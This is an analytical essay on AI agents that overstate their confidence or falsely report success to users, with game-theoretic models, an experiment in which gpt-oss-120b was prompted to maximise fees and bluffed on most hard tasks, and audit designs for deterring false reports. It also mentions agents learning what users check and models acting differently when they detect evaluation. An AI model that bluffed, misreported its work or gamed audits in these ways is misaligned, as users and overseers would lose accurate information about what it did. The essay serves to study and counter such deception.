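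For the first round, this result depends on which equilibria of the last round one allows. Arghal and colleagues exclude any that leave both sides worse off than another equilibrium would. Without this restriction, they can construct a case where the agent reports truthfully. In that case, the user responds to a high report in the first round by refusing all work in the second, although both would gain if she accepted high reports. The fee the agent loses exactly cancels the one it has just earned, so the agent is honest only in the weak sense that it would earn the same whatever it reported.

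### When a failure ends the user's trust

A strategic agent's willingness to bluff depends on what one more result would do to its reputation. Go back to the agent known to find 60% of tasks easy, which keeps its work only if the user's belief in its honesty is at least 25%. Arghal and colleagues divide reputations above that level into three regions, according to what would happen if every strategic agent bluffed. In the example, the boundaries are:

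| Region | Belief in honesty | After a high report, the user still trusts the agent | The agent bluffs on every hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Above 65% | Whatever the outcome | Always |
| Fragile | 29% to 65% | Only after a success | If the current fee is worth more than 0.7 of the next |
| Exposed | 25% to 29% | Never | If the current fee is worth more than the next |

In the exposed region, the relationship ends even when the agent succeeds. For example, a high report followed by a success lowers a belief of 27% to 23%, below the 25% the user requires. These boundaries change when the user is also unsure of the agent's ability. With the able and less able agents in the earlier table, the exposed region disappears because a success also raises the user's estimate of the agent's ability, and the fragile region then covers 25% to 78%.

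The 0.7 in the fragile region is the chance that a hard task fails. An agent that bluffs on a hard task collects the current fee but has a 70% chance of failing and losing the next one. An agent that truthfully reports low confidence gives up the current fee but is certain to get the next one. An impatient agent, one that values the current fee at more than 0.7 times the next, therefore bluffs every time.

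A patient agent in the fragile region can neither bluff every time nor stop altogether. If strategic agents never bluffed, the user would again put failures down to bad luck, and agents could bluff without penalty. In equilibrium they bluff just often enough that one failure lowers her belief that the agent is honest to the break-even level of 25%. They bluff more when her initial belief is higher, because she then excuses more failures. They bluff on 21% of hard tasks when her belief starts at 40%, 43% when it starts at 50%, and 75% when it starts at 60%.

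More patience doesn't reduce this rate, but it does change how often the user forgives a failure. She delegates again after 29% of failures if the current fee is worth half of the next, and after 86% if it is worth a tenth. A single user is unlikely to randomise so precisely, but a population of users could produce these rates if some forgave a failure and others didn't.

The user still benefits when strategic agents bluff less often. On the first task, with a belief of 50%, she averages 6.86 if they bluff on 43% of hard tasks and 6.4 if they bluff on all of them.

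These results come from a two-round game. Arghal and colleagues treat the second round as a stand-in for all later rounds, since an agent always has to weigh its present fee against the reputation that earns later fees. But the number of rounds affects what "robust" means. A belief of 80% survives one failed bluff, falling to 41%, but a second failure takes it to 11%. The second failure doesn't matter in a two-round game because no rounds follow it. An agent with a hundred tasks ahead would have to consider it, so the result that robust reputations always lead to full bluffing may not hold over long use.

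### When an agent hides an easy task

An agent might also understate its confidence. If the user then does the task herself, she never sees the agent's result, so the agent avoids a failure that would count against it. But an agent with an easy task normally just loses the fee by reporting low confidence.

A strategic agent gains from reporting low confidence on an easy task only if the user takes a low report to be at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents make this reversal difficult because they always report high confidence on easy tasks. Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents can reverse the meaning of reports only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest, whatever the fee or the value of the work. In such an equilibrium, strategic agents report low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on some hard ones.

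In one worked case, the user believes that 15% of agents are honest. Strategic agents report high confidence on 30% of their hard tasks and never on easy ones. The user never delegates after a high report, but does so after five in six low reports. Users and agents would have to arrive at this inverted use of reports together, which seems unlikely without a long history of distrust. A user who sees more low reports than she expected therefore has better explanations to consider first, such as harder tasks.

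### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues next had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, play the agent. They told it the rules, what the user believed about it, and whether its chance of success on the current task was 85% or 15%. Their payoffs set the delegation threshold at 60%. They created 100 situations by varying the user's beliefs and the weight on the first round's fee, and in each one they asked the model for 20 reports at each chance of success.

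The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of those it had been told it would probably complete. Its high-confidence reports on the tasks it expected to fail can't have been honest errors. But the prompt also told the model that it was strategic and asked it to maximise its fees, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would pursue fees without being asked to.

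The 56% also depends on the prompt's wording. It comes from a prompt that made the model write down the payoff it expected from each report, in both rounds, before choosing. A shorter prompt, which explained the payoffs and what the user could see, produced bluffs on 86% of hard tasks. Three other prompts produced rates in between. A company that deploys an agent could shift the agent's reports in the same way, through instructions that users never see.

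The table compares the model's bluffing with the theory's predictions. The patient columns average the three settings in which the current fee mattered less, and the impatient columns use the one in which it mattered most.

| Reputation | Patient, measured | Patient, predicted | Impatient, measured | Impatient, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 59% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Fragile | 56% | 57% | 69% | 100% |

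The model bluffed more when it was impatient, whether its reputation was fragile or robust. The theory predicts this for a fragile reputation, but patience should make no difference when the reputation is robust. The discrepancy may be because the payoffs the model wrote down understated certain outcomes. They put the probability that the user would accept a high report at 68% on average when acceptance was certain, and counted only 44% of the next fee when that fee was guaranteed.

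The model's choices made sense given those mistaken expectations. In 95% of the cases where its own figures favoured one report, it sent that report. If the mistakes kept the model from bluffing more often, a model that understood its user better would bluff more when its reputation was robust.

The model understated its confidence on under 2% of easy tasks. With so few cases, the experiment could hardly test when the model would understate, so it provides little evidence for or against the theory of hidden easy tasks.

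### Confidence on real questions

A coding agent isn't told its chance of success and has to estimate it. To test this case, Arghal and colleagues asked the same model each of a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once plainly and once inside the game. They compared the model's stated confidence with its accuracy across 1,088 such pairs.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
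| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers that were right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |

Overconfidence doubled in the game, but only about a third of the increase came from higher stated confidence. The rest came from less accurate answers, and the experimenters couldn't establish why accuracy fell. The last row is better evidence that the confidence reports got worse. In the game, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only half as well, and more than half of its reports were exactly 1.0.

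Users are most likely to act on the most confident reports. When the model stated a confidence of 0.9 or more, it was right 86.8% of the time when asked plainly and 74.0% in the game. If those were success rates on the programmer's own tasks, she would gain 7.7 on average by delegating after such a report at the first rate and 6.4 at the second.

The plain questions also show that a model can be overconfident when it has no fee to win. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence in language models to a small set of components that produce confident wording whether or not the answer is correct. Adjusting only the ten most important components greatly improved the match between confidence and accuracy. The paper suggests that the later stages of training may strengthen this tendency.

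Newer models don't necessarily give more useful reports. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on the narrow task described in its title. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so a confidence score was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. This was one unusual task, but the result is a reason not to assume that 90% from one model means the same as 90% from another.

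The user can correct for a fixed habit of overconfidence by treating tasks with a high report as a separate kind of task and applying the Beta rule to their checked outcomes. In the running example, an honest agent would succeed on 90% of tasks with a high report, and an agent that always bluffs would succeed on 66%. After delegating 20 such tasks to each, she would expect about 18 successes from the first and 13 from the second. An agent that bluffs on 43% of hard tasks succeeds on 77% of tasks with a high report, so she should act on its high reports even though it is strategic.

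This correction fails if the agent bluffs more as she comes to trust it. In the fragile region, tasks on which a patient strategic agent gave a high report would succeed 82.5% of the time when her belief in its honesty was 40%, but only 70% of the time when it was 60%. A success rate she measured while suspicious would therefore be too high once she trusted the agent more. The correction also can't restore detail that the reports leave out. She can learn that "100% sure" means 74%, but if the agent gives that report on most tasks, she still can't tell which of them will fail.

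### What false confidence costs the user

Arghal and colleagues use this distinction to divide the harm. They compare a naive user, who takes reports at face value, with a sophisticated one, who knows how often strategic agents bluff. The gains from delegation are what a user would earn with honest agents minus what she would earn with no agent.

In our example those gains are 1.2 per task. Suppose that 20% of agents are honest and the rest always report high. The naive user delegates after every high report and averages 5.92, which is 1.28 less than under honest reporting. The sophisticated user knows that success is only 69% likely, so she does the work herself and gets 6. That is 0.08 better than the naive user, but she still loses the other 1.2 because she can no longer tell from the reports which tasks to delegate.

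At the level of bluffing measured in the experiment, the naive user loses 68% of the gains from delegation. Missing information accounts for 71% of that loss, and no user could recover this part by interpreting the reports better. A sophisticated user therefore still loses about 48% of the gains. The unrecoverable share of the loss rises from 59% when the user thinks 10% of agents are honest to 95% when she thinks 90% are. When her trust is high, she is usually right to act on a high report, so scepticism would hardly change what she does.

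More capable agents reduce the harm but don't remove it. If all agents are strategic and none are able, the naive user loses 562% of the potential gains, so she would be far better off with no agent. If all are able, she loses 36%. She breaks even when about 64% are able.

A sophisticated user, who knows how often agents bluff, can earn less than a naive one if she underestimates the agents' ability. This happens when more than 73% of agents are able, because she quits after a single failure or low report even though the agent is still worth using.

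The 68% figure rests partly on assumptions. It covers two rounds, but the experiment measured reports only in the first. For the second, which accounts for about two-thirds of the naive user's loss, Arghal and colleagues assume that strategic agents always bluff. They also apply the able agent's bluffing rate to less able agents. That overstates the loss, since in a smaller test a model told that it was less able bluffed 11 percentage points less. The prompt wording has the opposite effect, because the version used for the 68% figure produced the least bluffing. Under another version, the loss reached 85%.

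"No user could recover" also applies only to users who see nothing but the reports and the outcomes of the work they delegate. The user in this game can't pay to verify work and can't reward accurate reports. The next section covers both options. The loss also depends on the assumption that the agent gains from every extra task. A company that charges a flat subscription earns nothing from one more delegated task, so it has less reason to want its agent to bluff.

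### People in place of the Bayesian user

The user in these experiments was a rule that updates perfectly rather than a person, and the model was told so. People choosing whether to rely on real agents seem to trust them too little in some cases and too much in others. *AI, Take the Wheel* followed 23 expert players who teamed up with 16 AI agents in a question-answering competition and could decide when to hand questions over. The players ignored correct suggestions in 3.7% of the cases where these could have helped, and followed misleading ones in 1.5%. The teams did better than either people or AI alone. But when a player and an agent disagreed, which is when the player would most need the agent's reported confidence, it was barely better than chance at showing who was right.

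Warning people about false confidence may not help them much. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports an experiment in which people who learned how well an AI's confidence matched its accuracy became better at spotting a poor match. But they trusted poorly matched systems less and often ignored them when they were right, so their decisions didn't improve. The sophisticated user who underestimates her agents makes a similar mistake when she doesn't delegate work that she should.

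A survey, *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), suggests tying statements of confidence to evidence about the particular task and to demonstrated performance. The programmer could ask the agent which similar tasks it has completed and which parts of this one it hasn't tried. A strategic agent could exaggerate its answers too, but she can compare them with her own records before she delegates. The survey adds that language models make it easier to simulate persuasive, deceptive agents, but that only studies with people can establish how people respond to them.

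## Choosing which outcomes to check

To interpret an agent's reports, the programmer needs to know how often they are false, and she can learn this only by checking some of them herself. Checking them all would use up much of the time she saves by delegating. Her choice of which reports to check affects how well she can estimate the agent's reliability and whether a strategic agent can gain by lying.

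### Estimating reliability from a sample

She should wait until the agent has reported, then audit a random sample of its reported successes. The agent then can't know when it writes a report whether she will check it, and the audited reports are representative of the rest. A sample of suspicious-looking results would contain too many failures, and a sample of results that are quick to test would probably contain too few. She can still investigate anything suspicious, perhaps with a program that compares reports with work records, but she should leave those extra checks out of the estimate.

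Suppose the agent reports success on 900 of 1,000 tasks. She audits 60 of the 900, and 45 hold up. Her estimate is then

reliability = share of tasks reported as successes × share of audited reports that hold up = 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675.

The standard error, the typical size of the error from random sampling, is 0.9 × √(0.75 × 0.25/60), or about 0.05. That is too large to show whether the agent's reliability is above or below the 0.7 threshold. If she started from a flat prior for the share of reports that hold up, there is still about a one-in-four chance that its reliability is above 0.7. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 380 audits.

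The extra audits may not be worthwhile. If she now does the work herself, learning the agent's exact reliability would gain her only about 0.1 per future task on average, because if its reliability is above 0.7, it is probably not far above. If each audit reduces her total gain by 1, another 320 audits would be worthwhile only if she had more than 3,200 tasks ahead.

Although many of the reports are false, they make her audits more informative. If she ignored them and audited 60 tasks drawn from all 1,000, the standard error would be 0.06, and she would need 87 audits to bring it down to 0.05. Her estimate assumes that reported failures are real. An agent seldom gains by reporting a success as a failure, but it might do so by mistake, for example when a test fails for an unrelated reason. If all 100 reported failures were really successes, the agent's reliability would be 0.775, so she should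 audit a few reported failures too. The estimate also covers only the kinds of task she delegates. She would need to delegate some tasks of other kinds on a trial basis before she could estimate its reliability on them.

### How trust removes the reason to check

A failed task has so far been a total loss to the programmer. If she finds the failure in time to redo the work, she gets back 6, the 10 that a success is worth minus her effort of 4. This makes the same agent more attractive. Suppose again that a check costs 1:

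| What she does | Average payoff per task |
|---|---|
| Works alone | 6.00 |
| Delegates, and redoes the failures the agent reports | 6.35 |
| Also checks every reported success, and redoes the false ones | 6.80 |

Even an agent with a reliability of 0.675 can be worth using if the user learns of its failures early enough. Checking a reported success gains her, on average, 6 times the chance that the report is false. Each check also takes 1 from her payoff, so checking is worthwhile if that chance is above one in six. Here it is one in four, so she should check every reported success. If nine in ten reported successes were true, a check would gain her only 0.6 on average, and she would stop checking.

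*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models the same choice in minutes. In one example, a worker takes five minutes on average to find a defect in an AI's draft and ten to repair it, while a missed defect takes up 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. A worker who knows the defect rate spends 12 minutes checking each draft if 10% are defective, and less than a minute if 1% are. In both cases, defects remain in 0.85% of the drafts. A better model therefore saves the worker time but doesn't reduce the defects she misses, until it is so good that she stops checking.

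Overestimating such a model wastes more time than underestimating it. If 10% of drafts are defective and the worker thinks only 1% are, she saves about 12 minutes per draft at first but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once someone has dealt with the extra defects. If she instead thinks errors are ten times more common than they are, she loses only 7 minutes. To be 95% confident that the defect rate is low enough to stop checking, she would need 352 audits with no defects.

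Lijo tested how too much trust affected an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When the reviewer was led to believe that the drafter erred one-tenth as often as it did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The reviewer was a model following explicit costs, so the experiment supports the theory's logic but is not evidence about people.

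Checking can also decline when workers judge the AI correctly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who know exactly how good the AI is. Checking is worth less to them the less often the AI fails, and a failure may harm them less than it harms their employer. They can therefore act sensibly and still check less than their employer would want. The change can also be abrupt, because a tiny difference in a worker's skill at checking can determine whether she checks carefully or delegates without checking at all.

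Once a user stops checking, she sees only the agent's reports and not its failures, so her trust no longer adjusts when its reliability changes. Suppose 95% of an agent's reported successes hold up, so the programmer stops checking, and then an update lowers the figure to 70%. Checking would now gain her 0.8 per report on average, but she can't know this without checking. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes a similar pattern called "throughput lock-in", in which users who start with high trust and want to get through a lot of work come to accept results by default, so they are slower to discover errors that might have changed their minds. Hila's account is a conceptual model without data on users.

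### Whether people keep checking

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some evidence that people's attention declines. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve individual commands, and they approved 97% of the requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. They caught 13.6% of these commands overall. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic published the figures to promote an automated replacement, which caught 89%. The testers were not working on their own projects, and approving a command is different from auditing a finished task. The decline over a session could also reflect boredom as much as trust.

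Experienced users may change how they supervise an agent, not just supervise it less. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study of real use in which experienced users let the agent proceed without approving each action but interrupted it more often. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that earlier research hadn't directly tested whether trust reduces checking in everyday chatbot use, and suggests that checking may be a routine that doesn't depend on trust.

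This kind of routine would solve the programmer's problem. If she always audits a random 10% of reported successes, she loses only 0.07 per report while 95% of them hold up. After the update, she would find an average of three failures in the ten audits from every hundred reports, up from 0.5, so she would probably notice the change within one or two hundred reports.

Software design can also encourage people to check. *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* (Doula, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study with 180 participants. In its framework, an assistant gives a recommendation and states how uncertain it is, and the user either accepts the recommendation or pays to verify it. According to Arghal and colleagues, the pilot added feedback after every item on whether the assistant had been right, along with a scoring rule that rewarded or penalised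 the user. With these changes, users verified more often and accepted wrong recommendations without checking about half as often.

This is encouraging, but part of the remedy would be hard to reproduce in ordinary work. Feedback after every item requires somebody to know the right answers already, and a user who delegates without checking doesn't know them. The pilot's assistant also expressed uncertainty in a fixed way, so the pilot doesn't show what would happen with an assistant that adapted to users' checking.

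Showing more detail about an AI's uncertainty may even reduce checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people difficult medical questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could check an answer by searching the web or following links. Those who saw a separate uncertainty score for each step of the model's reasoning checked less than those who saw no scores, and they were not reliably more accurate. They seem to have relied on the scores instead of looking answers up.

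### How many audits deter false reports

Random audits can also remove a strategic agent's reason to lie. Suppose the agent has failed at a task. If it reports success, it gains g if the user doesn't audit the report and loses L if she does. If it admits the failure, it gains and loses nothing. With an audit probability of a, lying gains it (1 − a)g − aL on average, which is zero or less once

a ≥ g/(g + L).

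With g = 1 and L = 9, auditing 10% of reported successes is enough. The rate has to rise with what the agent could gain from a false report. If it could gain 25 on one task, the audit rate for that task has to be at least 25/34, or about 74%. The programmer might therefore audit 10% of routine reports and every report about the production database.

Economists call this kind of problem *costly state verification*. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers an investor who can learn a firm's returns only by paying for an audit. The firm would like to understate its returns so that it can pay the investor less. The best contract with a fixed audit rule resembles a loan, in which the firm either pays an agreed sum without an audit or declares that it can't pay and is audited. The investor therefore audits only the claim that the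 firm could gain from making falsely. For an AI agent, that is usually a claim of success. Townsend also shows that random audits can be better for both sides than a fixed rule. His model assumes that audits are always accurate.

The 10% rate deters lying only if the user keeps to it. But if she expects every report to be true, an audit costs 1 and gains her nothing, so she would rather skip it, which would make lying profitable again. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, notes this problem and adds that outsiders can hardly monitor whether someone is following a random audit policy.

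*Inspection games* describe what happens when neither side can commit itself in advance. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines them as models of an inspector who wants to deter another party from breaking rules and, failing that, to detect violations quickly and with high probability. The theory grew out of arms control problems in the 1960s, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

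Suppose the programmer's agent has a reliability of 0.8, and she can redo any failure she learns about. She is willing to audit only if at least one in six reported successes is false. If she audited every report, the agent would stop lying, and she would have no reason to audit. In equilibrium, she audits 10% of reported successes and the agent misreports 80% of its failures, which makes one in six of its reported successes false. Her average payoff is 7.24 per task. If she could commit to auditing 10% regardless of what she believed, the agent would gain nothing by lying. Provided it then told the truth, her average payoff would be 8.12, mostly because she could redo every failure.

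Without commitment, a harsher penalty would let her audit less but wouldn't make the agent more truthful. If L rose from 9 to 19, she would audit 5% of reports instead of 10%, but the agent would still misreport 80% of its failures, because that rate depends on when she finds an audit worthwhile. Lowering the audit cost from 1 to 0.5 would help more, because the agent could then misreport only about 36% of its failures before she preferred to audit everything. If the agent had p = 0.9, at most one in ten reports could be false, so she would never audit at a cost of 1, and a strategic agent would misreport every failure.

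So it is worth leaving the decision to a script, which could select 10% of reported successes and hold back those changes until she has recorded a check. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) analyses similar policies, in which the auditor commits in advance to an audit probability for each possible report. It also considers policies that adjust these probabilities to the overall mix of reports. With such a policy, the programmer could audit more when an unusually high share of tasks were reported as successes.

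### What an AI has to lose

The formula also requires the AI to lose something when an audit catches it lying. For an agent that values future business, L can be the fees it would lose if the user stopped delegating to it. In the earlier example those fees were worth 19, so if the user would leave after catching a lie, auditing 5% of reports would deter a lie that gained the agent 1.

A copy of a model that gains nothing from later sessions has no such fees to lose, so L is 0 and the required audit rate is 100%. Even then, the agent does equally well by lying or telling the truth, so it has no incentive to be honest. The programmer can still use audits to measure the agent's reliability and find failed work to redo, as she can when false reports come from carelessness or habit.

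A developer has more power than a user because it can penalise false reports during training. If graders audit some reports and lower the model's reward when they find a false one, g and L become differences in reward that the developer can set. The developer could audit rarely and penalise heavily, although the model might learn to lie only where graders couldn't detect it. Penalising honest mistakes as well could teach the model to avoid difficult tasks.

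Checks can also reduce g by making it harder to get credit for work that only appears successful. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that buy such checks, for example hidden tests of an agent's code. Each additional unit of checking reduces the agent's incentive to pursue apparent success by the same proportion. When firms start with the mix of AI capacity and checking that is best for them, moving a little money from capacity to checking barely changes useful output, because the agents divert less of their capacity from useful work. This holds if the risk of losses that firms share stays the same.

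### Paying for accurate forecasts

A user might reward the agent for accurately stating its chance of success before it starts work, instead of auditing its reports afterwards. Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster gets its best average score by stating the true probability. One such rule sets the penalty to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If an agent's true chance of success is 0.3 and it states 0.7, its expected penalty is 0.4², or 0.16, higher than if it had stated 0.3.

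This works only if the forecast affects nothing else the agent cares about. If the programmer delegates whenever the agent states at least 0.7, and being chosen is worth more than 0.16 to it, the agent will exaggerate. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that to separate good tasks from bad ones, the user has to make her approval depend on the forecast in a way that gives the agent a reason to distort it.

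Their remedy is to raise the threshold for delegating and accept the exaggeration. Suppose being chosen is worth 0.04 to the agent, and the programmer delegates only when it states 0.9 or more. An agent with a true chance of 0.7 would break even by claiming 0.9, because it would incur an extra penalty of 0.2², or 0.04. It would gain from that claim if its true chance were higher and lose if it were lower. The programmer therefore delegates exactly the tasks she should, even though some of the forecasts are false. No threshold works if being chosen is worth more than 0.09, because an agent with a true chance of 0.7 would then gain even by claiming certainty.

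The calculation also assumes that the agent gets a score on every task, but the user can't score its forecasts for tasks she does herself. Suppose she applies the penalty only to tasks she delegates. An agent with a true 0.9 chance of success then faces an expected penalty of 0.09 even if it forecasts truthfully, which is more than the 0.04 it gains by being chosen. It would do better to state a chance low enough that she does the task herself and can't score the forecast.

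Earlier research that Lovén and Tarkoma cite found that random decisions can solve this part of the problem. The programmer could delegate a random 5% of the tasks with low forecasts and count each of their scores twenty times. The expected score would then be the same as if she had seen every outcome. But the agent would still have an incentive to earn the fee, and the programmer would lose by the experiment, because delegating a task with a 30% chance of success yields 2 on average, compared with 6 for doing it herself. She also usually can't set a commercial agent's rewards, so scoring rules are more useful to developers than to users.

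### Starting small, or waiting for failures

The programmer can start with small stakes and raise them later, which changes the agent's incentives without any payment. Suppose four tasks are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 to an agent, and lying on one means losing all the later ones. The agent then has more to lose than to gain by lying on any task but the last. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies this kind of arrangement between an adviser and a decision-maker whose aims may differ. When the potential conflict is large and initial trust is low, the best arrangement for both is for the stakes to rise over time. The greater the conflict, the smaller the stakes at first and the faster they grow.

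However, the result applies to AI agents only by analogy, because in their model the decision-maker may be biased, while here the adviser may be. The incentive also disappears on the last task, which is the largest, so the programmer still needs to audit the big tasks.

Waiting for failures to surface takes the least effort. Someone may eventually complain about a broken feature, but the programmer doesn't know how many failures she never hears about. Suppose she hears about 45 failures among the 900 reported successes. If half of all failures surface, there were 90, and the agent's reliability is 0.81. If one in five surfaces, there were 225, and its reliability is 0.675. If one in ten surfaces, there were 450, and its reliability is 0.45. This is the same identification problem as before, except that the unknown is the discovery rate instead of the misreport rate.

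A few audits could help her estimate the discovery rate. If three of the 15 false reports she found by random audits had already come to light on their own, about one in five failures surfaces. This estimate is rough with only 15 cases, and it changes as failures have more time to appear. Delay also matters because a failure can surface too late for the discovery to help. *Timely inspection and deterrence* considers inspections that are useful only if they detect a violation within a critical time. For the programmer, the deadline might be the software's release or the point when other work comes to depend on it.

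### When audits mislead

An audit can miss a false report. If the programmer's checks miss one in five, there were about 19 false reports among the 60, not just the 15 she found, and the agent's reliability is 0.62 instead of 0.675. The audit rate needed to deter lying also rises, from 10% to 12.5%. If her checks caught only 13.6% of false reports, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, she would have to audit 74% of reports.

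Weak checks can be hard to recognize. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites conflicting findings about programmers who inspect data by eye. In one study this helped them catch errors, but in another it made them overconfident in wrong results. The paper also cites evidence that people rely more on an AI when its output takes more effort to check, so they may check least where their checks are weakest. The programmer can test her checking method on results she already knows are wrong.

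Predictable audits can also mislead her. Suppose she always audits the first task of the day, and a strategic agent notices. It reports truthfully on those tasks and misreports failures on the others, so every report she audits is accurate. If it reports success on 90% of all tasks, she estimates its reliability at 0.9, though its true reliability could be 0.675. Auditing more first tasks would only make her more confident in the wrong estimate.

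An agent may also learn what its user checks. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proposes a safeguard for agents that revise their own methods and tests. A separate, hidden audit compares each new version with the current one, and the system rejects the new one if it does clearly worse. The agent learns only whether the system accepted its revision, not the audit's cases or scores. The agent's own reports therefore don't decide which version goes into use, though they may still be dishonest. A programmer who wants her agent to fix a failure usually has to explain what went wrong. That also shows the agent what she checks, so she should vary her checks over time.

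Models can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated. If an agent behaves differently when it detects a test, selecting outcomes at random or hiding the checks doesn't help. Audits of ordinary finished work are therefore safer evidence than specially built tests.
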